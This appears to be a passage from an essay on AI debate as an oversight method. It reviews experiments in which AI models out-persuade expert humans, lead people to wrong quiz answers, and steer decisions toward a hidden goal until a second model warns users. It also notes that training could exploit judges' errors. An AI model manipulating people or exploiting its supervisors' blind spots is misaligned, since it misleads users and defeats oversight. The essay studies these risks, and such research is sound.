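*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) later compared newer models with skilled people in the same kind of test. The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters, four of them world champions, who helped choose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. They shifted opinions by 8.3 points, and the AI models shifted them by 4.6 points more. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments was clearly more persuasive than the AI average. In another test, the AI persuaded people to give more of a £1 bonus to charity than professional fundraisers did.

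The AI's advantage came from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared within a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When held to human length and speed, the AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and it was only as persuasive as debaters who had trained against it. Word limits in debate experiments may therefore reduce an AI's persuasive skill, but they are unlikely to remove it, since the limited AI still matched well-prepared experts.

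Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders and others were much less accurate, but participants could hardly tell the difference. The number of false claims a speaker made had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants felt the speaker had lied or made things up. Participants also felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. Training can exploit this kind of systematic error when people supervise an AI.

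When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. That matters for politics but is little reassurance about AI debate, because a judge's verdict is used as a reward long before the effect can fade.

### When the question has a right answer

A change of opinion on housing policy is neither correct nor incorrect, so the political studies measure the accuracy of the claims rather than of people's conclusions. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) used quizzes instead. Participants answered ten two-option questions for money while Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a paid human tried to persuade them by chat to choose a particular answer, which was randomly assigned to be right or wrong.

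| Persuader | Participants chose the promoted answer when it was right | Participants chose it when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6% | 45.7% |
| Human | 85.1% | 35.4% |

Claude was more persuasive than the human persuaders, by 3.5 percentage points when it promoted a true answer and 10.3 points when it promoted a false one. If half the promoted answers were true, people would have answered correctly about 71% of the time with Claude and 75% with a human. The more persuasive speaker therefore left people less accurate, as the pessimists predict. Participants still rejected most of Claude's false answers, though some would have picked the right answer without any help.

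This resistance depends on what people already know. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students answered 30 questions, mostly on physics and probability, and got about half of them right. GPT-4.5 then discussed five of the questions with each student and argued for an assigned answer. On the first, which students had answered confidently, GPT-4.5 persuaded those who disagreed with it 84% of the time when it was right and 57% when it was wrong. On the last, which the researchers chose because the student was unsure of it, GPT-4.5 was not measurably more persuasive when it was right.

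In one version, students learned the correct answer after each conversation. An assistant that had been right four times then persuaded them 95% of the time on the last question, while one that had been wrong four times persuaded them 61% of the time. Without this feedback, the two assistants persuaded students about equally often, at 90% and 89%. A later experiment ended with a question that each student had answered correctly and with high confidence. Without feedback, an assistant that had been wrong every time still talked 48% of the students out of the right answer.

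The students did worst when they had little knowledge and no answer key, which are the conditions debate is meant for. The findings are weaker evidence about trained supervisors, because the participants were psychology undergraduates who spent a minute or two on each conversation. The problem also occurs outside quiz questions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* cites a study in which explanations written by a language model made people faster at fact-checking but led them to accept convincing wrong answers.

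A lone persuader can also move people towards the truth. *Just the Facts (2026)* found that conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by about 12 points, and that the reduction was about the same when the AI only supplied facts and counterarguments, without being told to persuade. But Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues note that other experiments have used AI to make people adopt such beliefs. With nobody arguing back, whether people move towards the truth depends on which beliefs the speaker promotes.

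### What an opponent would have to correct

Some of these errors look easy for an opponent to expose. An opponent could show a student an input on which a program fails, and the student could run the program to check. An opponent could also point out that a statistic appears nowhere in the story. The subtle fallacies in Wen and colleagues' trained arguments would be harder to expose, because the judge would have to understand the correction.

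If ten of a speaker's 25 claims are false, an opponent would need to refute only one of them under the rule that Irving and colleagues proposed. But an opponent trained on the same judge would also learn to make many claims, and about as many of its own might be false even when its answer is right. A judge who applied the rule strictly would then have reason to reject both sides. Short statements ease this problem because each debater has to rely on a few claims.

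None of these persuasion experiments had a second AI argue the opposite case. The closest is *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026), in which 120 people made decisions, such as whom to hire or which fund to buy, while talking to an AI that sometimes had a hidden goal. When it did, people made the decision it was steering them toward 65.4% of the time. That fell to 30.4% when a second, weaker model read the conversation and privately warned them about manipulation. The warnings also made people 8.6 points less likely to follow honest assistants.

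Unlike a debater, the second model had no answer to defend and no reward for winning, and the first AI could neither see its warnings nor reply to them. The result is good evidence that a second AI can protect people from a manipulative one, but a debater gains from discrediting even an honest opponent. The trained critics in the mathematics experiments raised false alarms about correct solutions for that reason. Nobody has tested how well people would resist false warnings of manipulation from a system trained to give them.
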